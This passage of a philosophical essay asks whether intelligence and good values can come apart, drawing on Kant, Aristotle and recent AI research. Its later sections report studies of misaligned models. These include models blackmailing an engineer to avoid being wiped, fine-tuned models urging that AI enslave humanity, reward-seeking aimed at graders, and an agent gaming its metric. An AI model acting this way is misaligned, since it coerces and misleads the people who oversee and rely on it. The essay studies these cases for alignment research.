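In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen thinks that an intelligent agent uses values to decide which options deserve attention, because it has to ignore nearly all of them. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms.

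Heylighen applies this idea to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next words in human-written text. Hardly anybody writes that killing innocent people is a kind of motor sport, so a model is very unlikely to write it either. If a user asks for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model will draw on what people have written about factories and materials, and Heylighen thinks there is no chance it would suggest using human flesh. He concludes that Bostrom's thesis does not apply to these models, because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge.

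The argument about relevance gives us reason to think that an intelligent agent needs *some* values, but they don't have to be good. A burglar walking down a street notices an open window and newspapers piling up on a doorstep. His values help him pick out what is relevant as efficiently as a police officer's do.

Chess and Go programs also show that an agent can pursue a single goal brilliantly without examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work only for particular kinds of problem. In the open world, he thinks, a machine fixed on one goal would be too rigid to be very intelligent. He may be right, which would rule out a highly intelligent paperclip-maker. But a highly intelligent mind could have many changeable values and still have bad ones. The would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings whom Heylighen gives as examples of the drive for dominance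 were flexible in this way.

His claim about language models also has limits that he partly recognises. He says developers need guardrails against users who ask for help making a bomb or writing a blackmail note, and that nobody can guarantee the guardrails will work. If good values were inseparable from a model's knowledge, the model would refuse these requests without extra training. The paper includes no experiments of its own on how closely a model's values and knowledge are connected.

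### Minds without final goals

Häggström and Dung both picture an intelligent agent as having a final goal that it uses to judge everything else. *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, rejects this picture. It argues that rational people don't have final goals and instead take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, which have their own standards of excellence.

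A good mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, and excellent mathematics tends to lead to more of it. The essay denies that her work divides neatly into means and ends, any more than one note in a melody is there only for the sake of the next. Its formula for this way of acting is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty, for example, wants there to be more of it, but won't lie to bring that about.

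The essay also gives a rule by which an agent could choose an action *a*. Applied to kindness, the value *U* of an action is

*U*(*a*) = *f*(kindness of *a*) + *g*(kindness expected from the agent's later actions).

Both *f* and *g* have an upper limit, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose that *f* can't exceed 10 and *g* can't exceed 3. A cruel act that scores 0 for its own kindness can never be worth more than 3, however much kindness it would lead to, so it loses to any ordinary kind act worth 6. An agent that maximised total kindness might choose the cruel act. The rule still allows small sacrifices, since an act worth 7 now and 3 later beats one worth 8 now and 1 later.

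If intelligent minds work like this, Häggström's argument about the paperclip-maker doesn't apply to them, because they have no single quantity by which to judge every proposed change of goal. Their abilities and values would also be hard to separate. A mathematician's sense of which problems are promising is part of both her skill and what she cares about.

The disagreement about final goals is partly about how to describe an agent. In a note, the essay allows that we could describe such an agent as maximising a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. It also says that agents who pursue a goal in the ordinary way "may well be a natural type" of agent. So the essay allows for a different kind of intelligent mind but doesn't show that the paperclip-maker is impossible.

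Practices needn't be good, either. A gang of pickpockets may train apprentices, admire fine work and pass on its standards for generations. The Gradient concedes that forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. It also raises the possibility that an AI marriage counsellor devoted to a couple on Mars might strip the Earth for computing power in order to counsel them better. It proposes making kindness, honesty and similar virtues into practices that govern everything an AI does. It argues that these virtues would be more stable than many people expect, but it still wants developers to aim for them in training, which would be unnecessary if intelligence produced them automatically.

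### Which kind of independence each objection would refute

To refute the claim that a highly intelligent mind can have bad goals, an objection has to show that no such mind is possible. The argument from moral discovery would do this if every superintelligence discovered the moral truths and the resulting motivation always outweighed its other motives. The Kantian view that Chalmers describes would also do this if high intelligence guaranteed full rationality. Müller and Cannon deny that the combination of high intelligence and bad goals is credible for general intelligence, but they accept it for planning skill. Heylighen's argument, at its strongest, would rule out highly intelligent minds with a single rigid goal, but not highly intelligent tyrants.

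Statistical independence is much easier to refute, because a tendency for intelligence and good goals to occur together would be enough. Railton's claim about what machines would learn by default would refute it if that included good goals, and so would Heylighen's claim about language models. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Bostrom's thesis almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models, but accepts that it is logically possible. None of this contradicts Bostrom's thesis.

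Causal independence would fail if Railton were right that we can't remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its intelligence, provided this sensitivity includes caring. It would also fail if reflection regularly led general intelligences to change their goals, or if skill and values developed together as they do in the essay's mathematician. But a causal connection could also make a machine's goals worse, since a machine that became more intelligent might reflect on the decent goals its designers gave it and decide to drop them.

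## Can good judgment exist without a good will, or a good will without judgment?

The power of judgment is harder to separate from morality than the other talents Kant names. We value it in moral matters as well as practical ones, as when a friend can tell that an honest remark would only be cruel. If only people with a good will could have this ability, Kant could not say that it becomes evil in people without one.

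The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC) had dealt with a similar problem by distinguishing two abilities that both look like good judgment.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.12–13), Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do what it takes to hit any target we set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but if the target is bad, it is "mere smartness" in W. D. Ross's translation, or "ruthless" in a plainer one, *Book 6*.

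Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what makes a human life good as a whole, not just about health or strength. Aristotle says it can't exist without cleverness, but it also requires virtue, because all reasoning about what to do starts from some view of what is best. Suppose two mayors each have to choose a site for a hospital. One wants as many sick people as possible to be able to reach it, and the other wants it to raise the value of his brother's land. The second mayor may plan just as carefully, but he lacks practical wisdom because he starts from a wrong view of what is best.

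Aristotle thinks the right starting point for deciding how to act is "not evident except to the good man", because wickedness deceives people about it. He doesn't think vice spoils all thinking, though. He says pleasure and pain distort judgments about what to do, but not judgments about the angles of a triangle.

Cleverness is very close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, and it fits his orthogonality thesis, since an ability to hit any target can serve any final goal. Practical wisdom doesn't fit, because nobody can have it and also have a thoroughly bad final goal. But Bostrom's thesis is only about skill at prediction and planning, so practical wisdom isn't a counterexample. Aristotle also allows that a clever bad man will calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, though what he gets will be "a great evil".

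Some of this may also be a matter of definition. If "practical wisdom" means cleverness plus good ends, then only good people can have it. The claim that wickedness blinds people to what is good is more substantive, because it could be false. Kant would have rejected it in this form, since he thought that even the most wicked person knows the moral law but puts other motives first.

### Why rules are not enough

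Kant's account of judgment starts from the fact that rules are general. Suppose a hospital has a rule that nurses must isolate any patient with an infectious rash. A nurse then has to decide whether the rash in front of her is infectious. The hospital could add a second rule, that rashes with blisters count as infectious, but she would still have to decide whether these small raised spots are blisters. A third rule defining blisters would raise the same question, so at some point somebody has to recognise a case without a further rule for doing so.

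This regress led Kant to think nobody can teach judgment (A133/B172). In the *Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says a physician, judge or ruler may know the rules of his profession well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them. Kant calls a lack of judgment stupidity, thinks it has no cure, and says it is often found in learned people. Examples sharpen judgment, and he calls them its "go-cart", a frame that helps a child learn to walk. But they rarely match a rule exactly, and people who rely on them may start to treat principles as formulas.

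No moral law can specify how to apply it in every case, so Kant, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, calls for a judgment sharpened by experience. This judgment is also needed to gain the laws "access" to the human will, because people with many desires can grasp the idea of morality more easily than they can live by it (4:389).

Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, explains both jobs by distinguishing kinds of action from particular actions. Telling a lie is a kind of action, while telling your grandmother last Christmas that you liked the sweater she bought you is a particular one. We can establish by reason that lying is wrong, but we need judgment to find something honest to say about the sweater, and there will usually be several possibilities. The distinction also helps explain how judgment gives the law access to the will. Someone may resolve always to tell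 the truth, then shy away when she finds out what that means this afternoon. Dunn suggests that she may not be able to commit herself fully until she knows what it means.

Dunn reports that the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner sees no gap between knowing a rule and applying it, because he thinks anyone who properly understands a rule can already apply it when the circumstances arise. On that view, a physician who can't recognise typhoid in a patient doesn't fully understand what typhoid is. Judgment would then be part of understanding, not a separate talent. It still wouldn't depend on morality, though, since a murderer can also understand typhoid.

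### Which of the two does Kant's power of judgment resemble?

In most of its uses, the power of judgment is like cleverness. Whether a doctor can recognise typhoid has nothing to do with whether he wants the patient to live. (The two abilities aren't identical, because cleverness is about reaching a target, and a person can recognise a case without having any target in mind.)

Moral cases are less straightforward, and Dunn describes two views of them. On the "deflationary" view, working out what honesty requires is the same skill that a doctor uses in diagnosis, applied to actions. On the "robust" view, it is a distinct skill. Dunn favours the robust view, partly because we have no reason to expect a doctor who is expert at spotting pneumonia to be expert at telling whether a remark is a lie. That seems right, but it doesn't show that moral judgment requires a good will, since chess is also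 a distinct skill from diagnosis and bad people can play it.

Dunn also says in a note that someone can judge correctly which action a moral principle calls for and then refuse to take it. Such a person has judgment in Kant's sense but lacks practical wisdom in Aristotle's, so the two can't be the same.

A third ability in Aristotle, which he calls understanding, is a better match, though Kant uses the word differently. It is the ability to judge soundly what other people say about matters that call for practical wisdom. Aristotle writes that practical wisdom issues commands, but "understanding only judges". He expected to find both in the same people, but if they are different abilities, someone could have one without the other. A successful blackmailer probably has understanding without practical wisdom, because he has to be able to tell a disgrace from an embarrassment, just as the confidence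 trickster has to notice trust in order to exploit it.

The blackmailer may be a worse judge of himself than of others. If Aristotle is right that pleasure and pain distort our judgments about what to do, the blackmailer may see exactly what his victims did wrong, yet sincerely believe that he is only charging them for his discretion. A bad will can therefore bias moral judgment without destroying it, especially where the person's own interests are involved.

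Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, suggests a closer connection between judging and caring. If we always needed another rule to decide whether a case fits a rule, we could never reach a judgment. Perhaps we stop this regress by *feeling* that the case fits. Feeling would then help us work out what morality requires, as well as move us to do it. If that feeling were concern for other people, someone without it could not judge moral cases at all.

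But Dunn thinks that feeling guides us when we apply any concept, even one like "tree". Zinkin describes a similar feeling of rightness when somebody gets a joke. We can have this sense that things fit together without caring about anyone, so Dunn's suggestion doesn't rule out the blackmailer.

### What a good will needs from judgment

An elderly woman feels sick and tired, and her pulse is slow. Her doctor badly wants to help her. He knows from his textbooks that too much heart medicine can cause these symptoms, but he doesn't see that this is such a case. He diagnoses a stomach infection and tells her to keep taking her heart tablets. Her nephew, who will inherit her house, realises that the medicine is causing her symptoms and that she is already close to a fatal dose, and he puts more of it in her soup. Either man's actions alone could have killed her.

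The doctor knows the relevant rule, so he has the understanding he needs, but he lacks judgment. Nothing so far suggests a fault in his will. The nephew has both understanding and judgment, at least in medicine, but lacks a good will. On Kant's view he also knows that murder is wrong, so he need not be confused about the moral case either. Aristotle would say that he lacks practical wisdom, because he values a house above his aunt's life.

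Aristotle notices that in an art such as medicine, we think better of someone who makes a mistake on purpose than of someone who can't help it, while in practical wisdom the deliberate mistake is worse. If the nephew were also a doctor, killing his aunt on purpose would not count against his medical skill, but the real doctor's honest mistake does count against his.

How much we should blame the doctor depends on what else he could have done. A good will, as Kant describes it, summons all the means in its control (4:394). If the doctor had a leaflet about the tablets in his desk and didn't bother to read it, he fell short of this, and the fault was partly in his will. If he read it, telephoned a colleague and still got the diagnosis wrong, Kant would say that his will kept its full worth.

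A person with a good will must therefore use whatever intelligence he has, including any that helps him see where he is likely to go wrong. A doctor who knows he is poor at diagnosis and really wants his patients to recover will consult a better diagnostician. So a good will often makes people's judgments more accurate, although it can't give them a talent they were born without.

Aristotle is less generous to people who mean well but judge badly. He says some people are naturally brave or fair, but without reason these qualities do harm, much as a strong body moving without sight may fall heavily. He thinks nobody is good in the strict sense without practical wisdom. Kant could agree that such people do harm and still deny that the harm makes their will any worse.

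Even on Kant's view, a good will presumably needs a little judgment to exist, although more judgment would not add to its worth. A man with no power of judgment at all could never recognise that he had made a promise, that today was the day to keep it, or that walking to the station was a way of keeping it. He might accept that people should keep their promises, but he could never act on the principle, and it is hard to see how he could summon any means of doing so.

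A bad person can have as much understanding and wit as anyone, and can judge medical questions or other people's conduct just as well. The part of Kant's list hardest to separate from a good will is judgment about what one ought to do oneself when doing it would require a sacrifice.

### Could a machine judge moral cases well without caring about them?

If the blackmailer can judge moral cases without caring about right and wrong, a machine presumably could too. Language models can already pick out much of what matters in a moral case. In an earlier test, professional philosophers wrote rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas, listing what a good analysis should cover, and even the best models' answers scored surprisingly badly against them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) made a fairer comparison by having models write their own rubrics, which captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations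 in the philosophers'.

Real cases, however, include irrelevant facts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes plausible reasoning about simple cases from reasoning that holds up amid distracting details. The second is closer to what Kant's physician needs when treating a patient. The paper also warns against using one model to grade another's moral sensitivity unless we already know that the grader is highly morally sensitive itself. This problem is rather like Kant's regress, because even a grader with a detailed marking scheme needs judgment to apply it.

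A model may also give a good answer for the wrong reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the work of Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. They worry that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

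A model might fail to respond to the features that make an answer right, or it might respond to them without caring about them. A jeweller can appraise a diamond correctly because she sees its flaw, even if she has no wish to own diamonds. Similarly, a model could condemn a promise-breaker because he broke his promise, and not because the wording resembled something in its training, yet have no motive to keep promises itself.

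*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That use of the term is reasonable, but it builds caring into the definition, as Aristotle did with practical wisdom, so it leaves open how accurately a machine without concern for others could judge.

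A gap between what a model says and what it chooses is also hard to interpret. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that, regardless of size, they overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development. Some gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. Such a model might be judging well and failing to act on its judgment, like Kant's wicked man, or its justification might never have been a judgment. Aristotle thought that young people could become good mathematicians, but that in subjects requiring experience they "merely use the proper language" without conviction. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes to test for this with dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer is wrong.

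A machine that passed would have shown that it can judge, but not that it would share its judgment honestly. Similarly, the nephew knew exactly what was wrong with his aunt but had strong reasons not to tell the doctor.

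## Do intelligence and good conduct go together in people and in AI systems?

More intelligent people behave slightly better on average, but the difference is too small to predict much about any one person. In AI systems, the relationship depends heavily on how developers train them. These findings are evidence about whether intelligence and goals are statistically or causally independent. They can't rule out a brilliant mind with bad goals, since even a few clever criminals prove that the two can go together.

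### Intelligence and misconduct in people

In psychology, the "dark triad" is psychopathy (roughly, callousness without remorse), narcissism, and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Clever people might score higher on these traits because they are better at exploiting others, or lower because they can get what they want honestly. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* and found no consistent support for either idea.

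Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) pooled 143 studies in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* and found a small negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy of about −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The correlation was a little stronger, at about −0.13, for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that often involves repeated lawbreaking.

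A correlation of −0.07 is very weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, and the top 5 per cent of people on psychopathy count as "highly psychopathic", then nearly 4 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 are still highly psychopathic. Intelligence and psychopathy are therefore not statistically independent, but an IQ test would be little use to an employer trying to screen out psychopaths.

We also can't infer the cause from these correlations. Poverty or a head injury could lower someone's test score and get them into trouble, and careful offenders are probably less likely to be caught and end up in a study.

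In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted volunteers into groups with higher or lower intelligence and had the members of each group play games for money with one another. In one game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more in a single round by cheating, but both players do better over time if they cooperate. The more intelligent groups ended up cooperating much more. The difference was large when players had to give up a quick gain to avoid later losses. Sorting people by agreeableness or conscientiousness also produced differences between groups at first, but those faded.

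This is better evidence of a causal connection, but the connection may not be with good goals. Suppose cheating earns a player £2 extra now and costs her £3 in every later round, because her partner stops cooperating. If she can plan ahead, she will probably cooperate even if she doesn't care about her partner, though she might cheat in the last round if she knew it was the last. Kant would call her cooperation prudence, like that of his honest man who tells the truth because lies are hard to keep consistent.

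Some people with bad characters also understand morality well. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite earlier work suggesting that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and grasp moral norms well without feeling any motivation to follow them.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to test whether people assume that a more intelligent machine is also more moral.

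In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some learned that experts had found the agent's intelligence to be extremely high or very low, and they rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. In the next study, participants read that a pill had made Tom superhumanly intelligent, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI. They rated both as more moral than before, but the increase was 0.89 points larger for the AI on a seven-point scale.

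"Moral" could mean being good at telling right from wrong or wanting to do what is right, so Myers and Everett asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately in their later studies. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

People still expected a more intelligent agent to have better moral motivation. In a study of 362 people, a boost in intelligence raised ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation with an effect size of 1.07, compared with 0.56 for Tom (psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large). In the last study, 365 people said directly how much they thought the boost would change the agent. They expected substantial changes in both moral competence and moral motivation, but a larger one in competence.

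They also expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, because someone might trust a cleverer machine to do its job but realise it could do more damage if it went wrong. The finding about danger is shaky, though, because in the study of 362 people, the boost made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous.

Some of these results may come from a halo effect, in which people assume that anyone with one good quality has others. Myers and Everett argue that this can't be the whole explanation, partly because participants thought intelligence would improve an agent's moral competence more than its motivation. This is reasonable, but a halo effect could be stronger for some qualities than for others. The participants also knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so they had to guess its other qualities.

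### Do more capable AI models behave better?

The participants may have been partly right about today's AI systems. Myers and Everett cite studies by Takemoto and a colleague as evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. If so, intelligence and this kind of moral performance are correlated in current models.

Myers and Everett attribute most of this correlation to safety training. Developers spend heavily on having people rate a model's answers and on trying to provoke bad behaviour so that they can correct it. According to Myers and Everett, highly capable models without such training, or retrained to remove its effects, don't show the same correlation. People who trust a model because it is clever may therefore be roughly right at the moment, but for the wrong reason. Their trust would be misplaced if competition led a company to cut its spending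 on safety.

Agreeing with human moral judgments is also different from acting on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes tests of how models act when they have an opportunity to behave badly. In one fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email discovers that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

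In a typical piece of reasoning that led to a threat, the model recognised that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead anyway. It reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so once it had been wiped.

More capable models were not reliably better or worse on these tests. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misconduct than Claude Sonnet 4, a less powerful model in the same family. Yet the later and more capable Claude Opus 4.5 had a misconduct rate of zero. Anthropic had substantially changed its safety training between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. This comparison covers only three models, but it fits Myers and Everett's explanation better than the idea that intelligence itself improves conduct.

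### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Developers can also change a model's conduct without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice, or said that AI should enslave humanity, in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions.

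Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class. That model didn't show the same broad change, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result. Perhaps the first model learned something more like "be the kind of assistant that harms its users".

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without using code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the answers were coherent.

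Railton suggests that removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would damage its other abilities. These models behaved much worse but could still hold a sensible conversation, which is only weak evidence against him. A model can write fluent English and still have become worse at mathematics, and it might still detect what is morally important while acting against it.

Different kinds of bad conduct seem to be connected, so training a model in one can bring out others. This effect, called emergent misalignment, counts against a simple version of causal independence in which each goal can be changed without affecting the others.

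### Teaching a model the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues found that good conduct can spread in a similar way. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. This reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then changed the examples so that the AI explained its values more fully as it resisted, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI had behaved well in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning probably made most of the difference.

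The most efficient training used conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. A factory manager might ask whether to hide a failed inspection so that 200 people could keep their jobs. The assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave. Training on this advice cut the rate of misconduct to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues needed about 28 times as much text to get the same result from examples of an AI resisting temptation.

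Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader set of audits, but training on temptations had not. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs were similarly successful. In one experiment, a large collection of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

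These results don't show that the models came to care about the people they might have harmed. The tests cover a limited number of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing a name presumably doesn't change a model's intelligence, so a model's conduct can vary a good deal while its abilities stay the same.

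Examples of good conduct may not determine which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave, and then trained them further on examples of good conduct. Two models given the same further training could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications. Similarly, two pupils may draw different lessons from the same story about a truthful shopkeeper if one has learned that honesty is a duty and the other that it is good for business.

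### Good conduct for the sake of the grader

A model might behave well only because good behaviour earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a program called a grader, which scores the model's answers. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

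Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model, since doing the task well and pleasing the grader usually require the same answer. Højmark and colleagues therefore created cases where the two conflicted. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which its grader rewarded one programming style and its users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as two ways of telling a computer to repeat an instruction.

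Call the styles A and B, and let *r* be how often a copy uses style A rather than B. The measure is then

grader gap = *r*(grader rewards A, users prefer B) − *r*(grader rewards B, users prefer A).

If the first copy uses style A 80 per cent of the time and the second uses it 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be about zero for a model that responded to neither the grader nor the users, however often it used style A, and negative for a model that followed its users.

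Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow in later versions. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as the users and OpenAI's leadership.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one of them, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The honesty of a late version of o3 depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the honesty of an early version did. A model that keeps its promises only because it thinks honesty earns a high score may stop keeping them once it believes that nobody is grading.

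To check whether the gap measures reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose habits they already knew. A model that had learned to exploit loopholes in its scoring had an average gap of 86 points on one programming style, compared with 33 for the original version. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on a set of short programming tasks the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

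This is good evidence that training for capability can change what a model aims at, but it comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result for a course project and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A failed replication in a different model doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning and greater capability don't automatically produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of the training may matter.

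### How training for ability changes conduct

Developers need not reward a habit for it to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection. Suppose we want to know how often a model flatters its users. Let *s* be the amount of flattery in a particular answer, and *T* the average amount across all the answers the model might give. A step of training multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor *ω*. The change in the average is

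Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω* Δ*s*).

The first term is the covariance between *ω* and *s*, which is positive if training tends to favour flattering answers. The second term accounts for changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the answer itself, because a sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are flattering, and we score those 1 and the others 0. If a training step multiplies the probability of the flattering answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the covariance between score and multiplier is 0.1, and flattery rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the developers were rewarding flattery or something that happened to go with it.

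Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each accompanied by a suggestion from the user. The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across experiments. When at least half were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Agreeing with the user had been a useful shortcut, since a suggestion that is right half the time is more reliable than guessing among four options.

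The model in that experiment learned a bad habit because the habit helped it score well on a test of ability. Good habits could spread in the same way. In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied only how a trait related to answer quality. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. Training for ability can therefore make a model's conduct better or worse. Rewarding correct answers should make a model more careful if careful answers are usually correct, but it should make the model bluff if bluffing usually impresses the grader.

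A trait also has to be present before training can select it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, uses a similar idea from population genetics to predict how behaviours will change, based on how common each behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins and how large an advantage it has under the reward. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79. Accurate predictions of this kind might let developers spot a bad habit before it spreads.

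Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives another mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers confirmed it in experiments with different reinforcement learning set-ups. They want to find the pressures that spread bad traits so that developers can address the cause instead of only correcting the resulting conduct.

### Moving conduct and ability apart

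The experiments with o3 and the arithmetic model suggest that intelligence and good conduct are often not causally independent when developers try to make a model more intelligent. The training that improves a model's abilities also shapes its habits, and some of those habits may amount to new goals.

Developers have had more success changing a model's conduct while leaving its intelligence much the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten kinds of misconduct in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes. The agent then tried to improve the model's scores on several safety tests while largely preserving its general capability.

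The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misconduct. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used in their search, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same problems, but the agents' best methods worked better than theirs.

"Largely" preserving capability allows for some loss, and the agents had to aim for this result, so it may not happen by default. Less measured deception also doesn't prove that a model's goals have changed, because a reward-seeking model could learn to be honest only when it expects somebody to check. Even so, results like these would be hard to get if a model's conduct were simply a by-product of its intelligence.

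Railton could accept all of this, since he didn't claim that a model's present conduct is as good as its intelligence allows. A harder test of his view would be to make a highly capable model behave much worse and see whether it lost any of its other abilities. Experiments on emergent misalignment come close to this, but a convincing version would have to measure demanding skills such as long-range planning and scientific reasoning, and test whether the model could still recognise its own wrongdoing.

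## Whose will decides whether a machine's intelligence is good?

Kant holds that a talent is good only if "the will that is to make use of" it is good. In a person that will is easy to find. A forger's own will, for example, directs his sharp eye. A machine's intelligence may carry out its user's wishes, stay within limits its developer set, or pursue a goal that it picked up in training and nobody chose. To apply Kant's condition to a machine, we first have to work out which will, if any, is using its intelligence.

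### Machines as tools

When someone uses a machine as a tool, the user's will decides whether the machine's intelligence is good. To its user, an intelligent machine is more like wealth than a talent, and Kant says in his opening that wealth and power are good only when a good will directs them.

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers using AI would outpace the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

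Finding a security flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder wants to fix it or exploit it. An art conservator and a forger also need the same eye for detail, but they are different people, whereas a single AI model can work for an honest researcher and a thief on the same afternoon. If the model is only a tool, we can judge its intelligence good or bad only in each use, not as a whole.

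The same month, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention. On Kant's account, the skill that produced those comments still became evil, even if they did almost no harm.

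OpenAI could ban these users, but a hammer's maker can't take the hammer back from a burglar. Even when a chatbot acts as a tool, its developer's will may have some influence over how people use it.

### Machines with goals of their own

Suppose a librarian asks an AI agent to reduce the number of overdue books. She and the company that built the agent both mean well. But during training the agent earned high scores whenever a number improved, and it now extends every due date by ten years.

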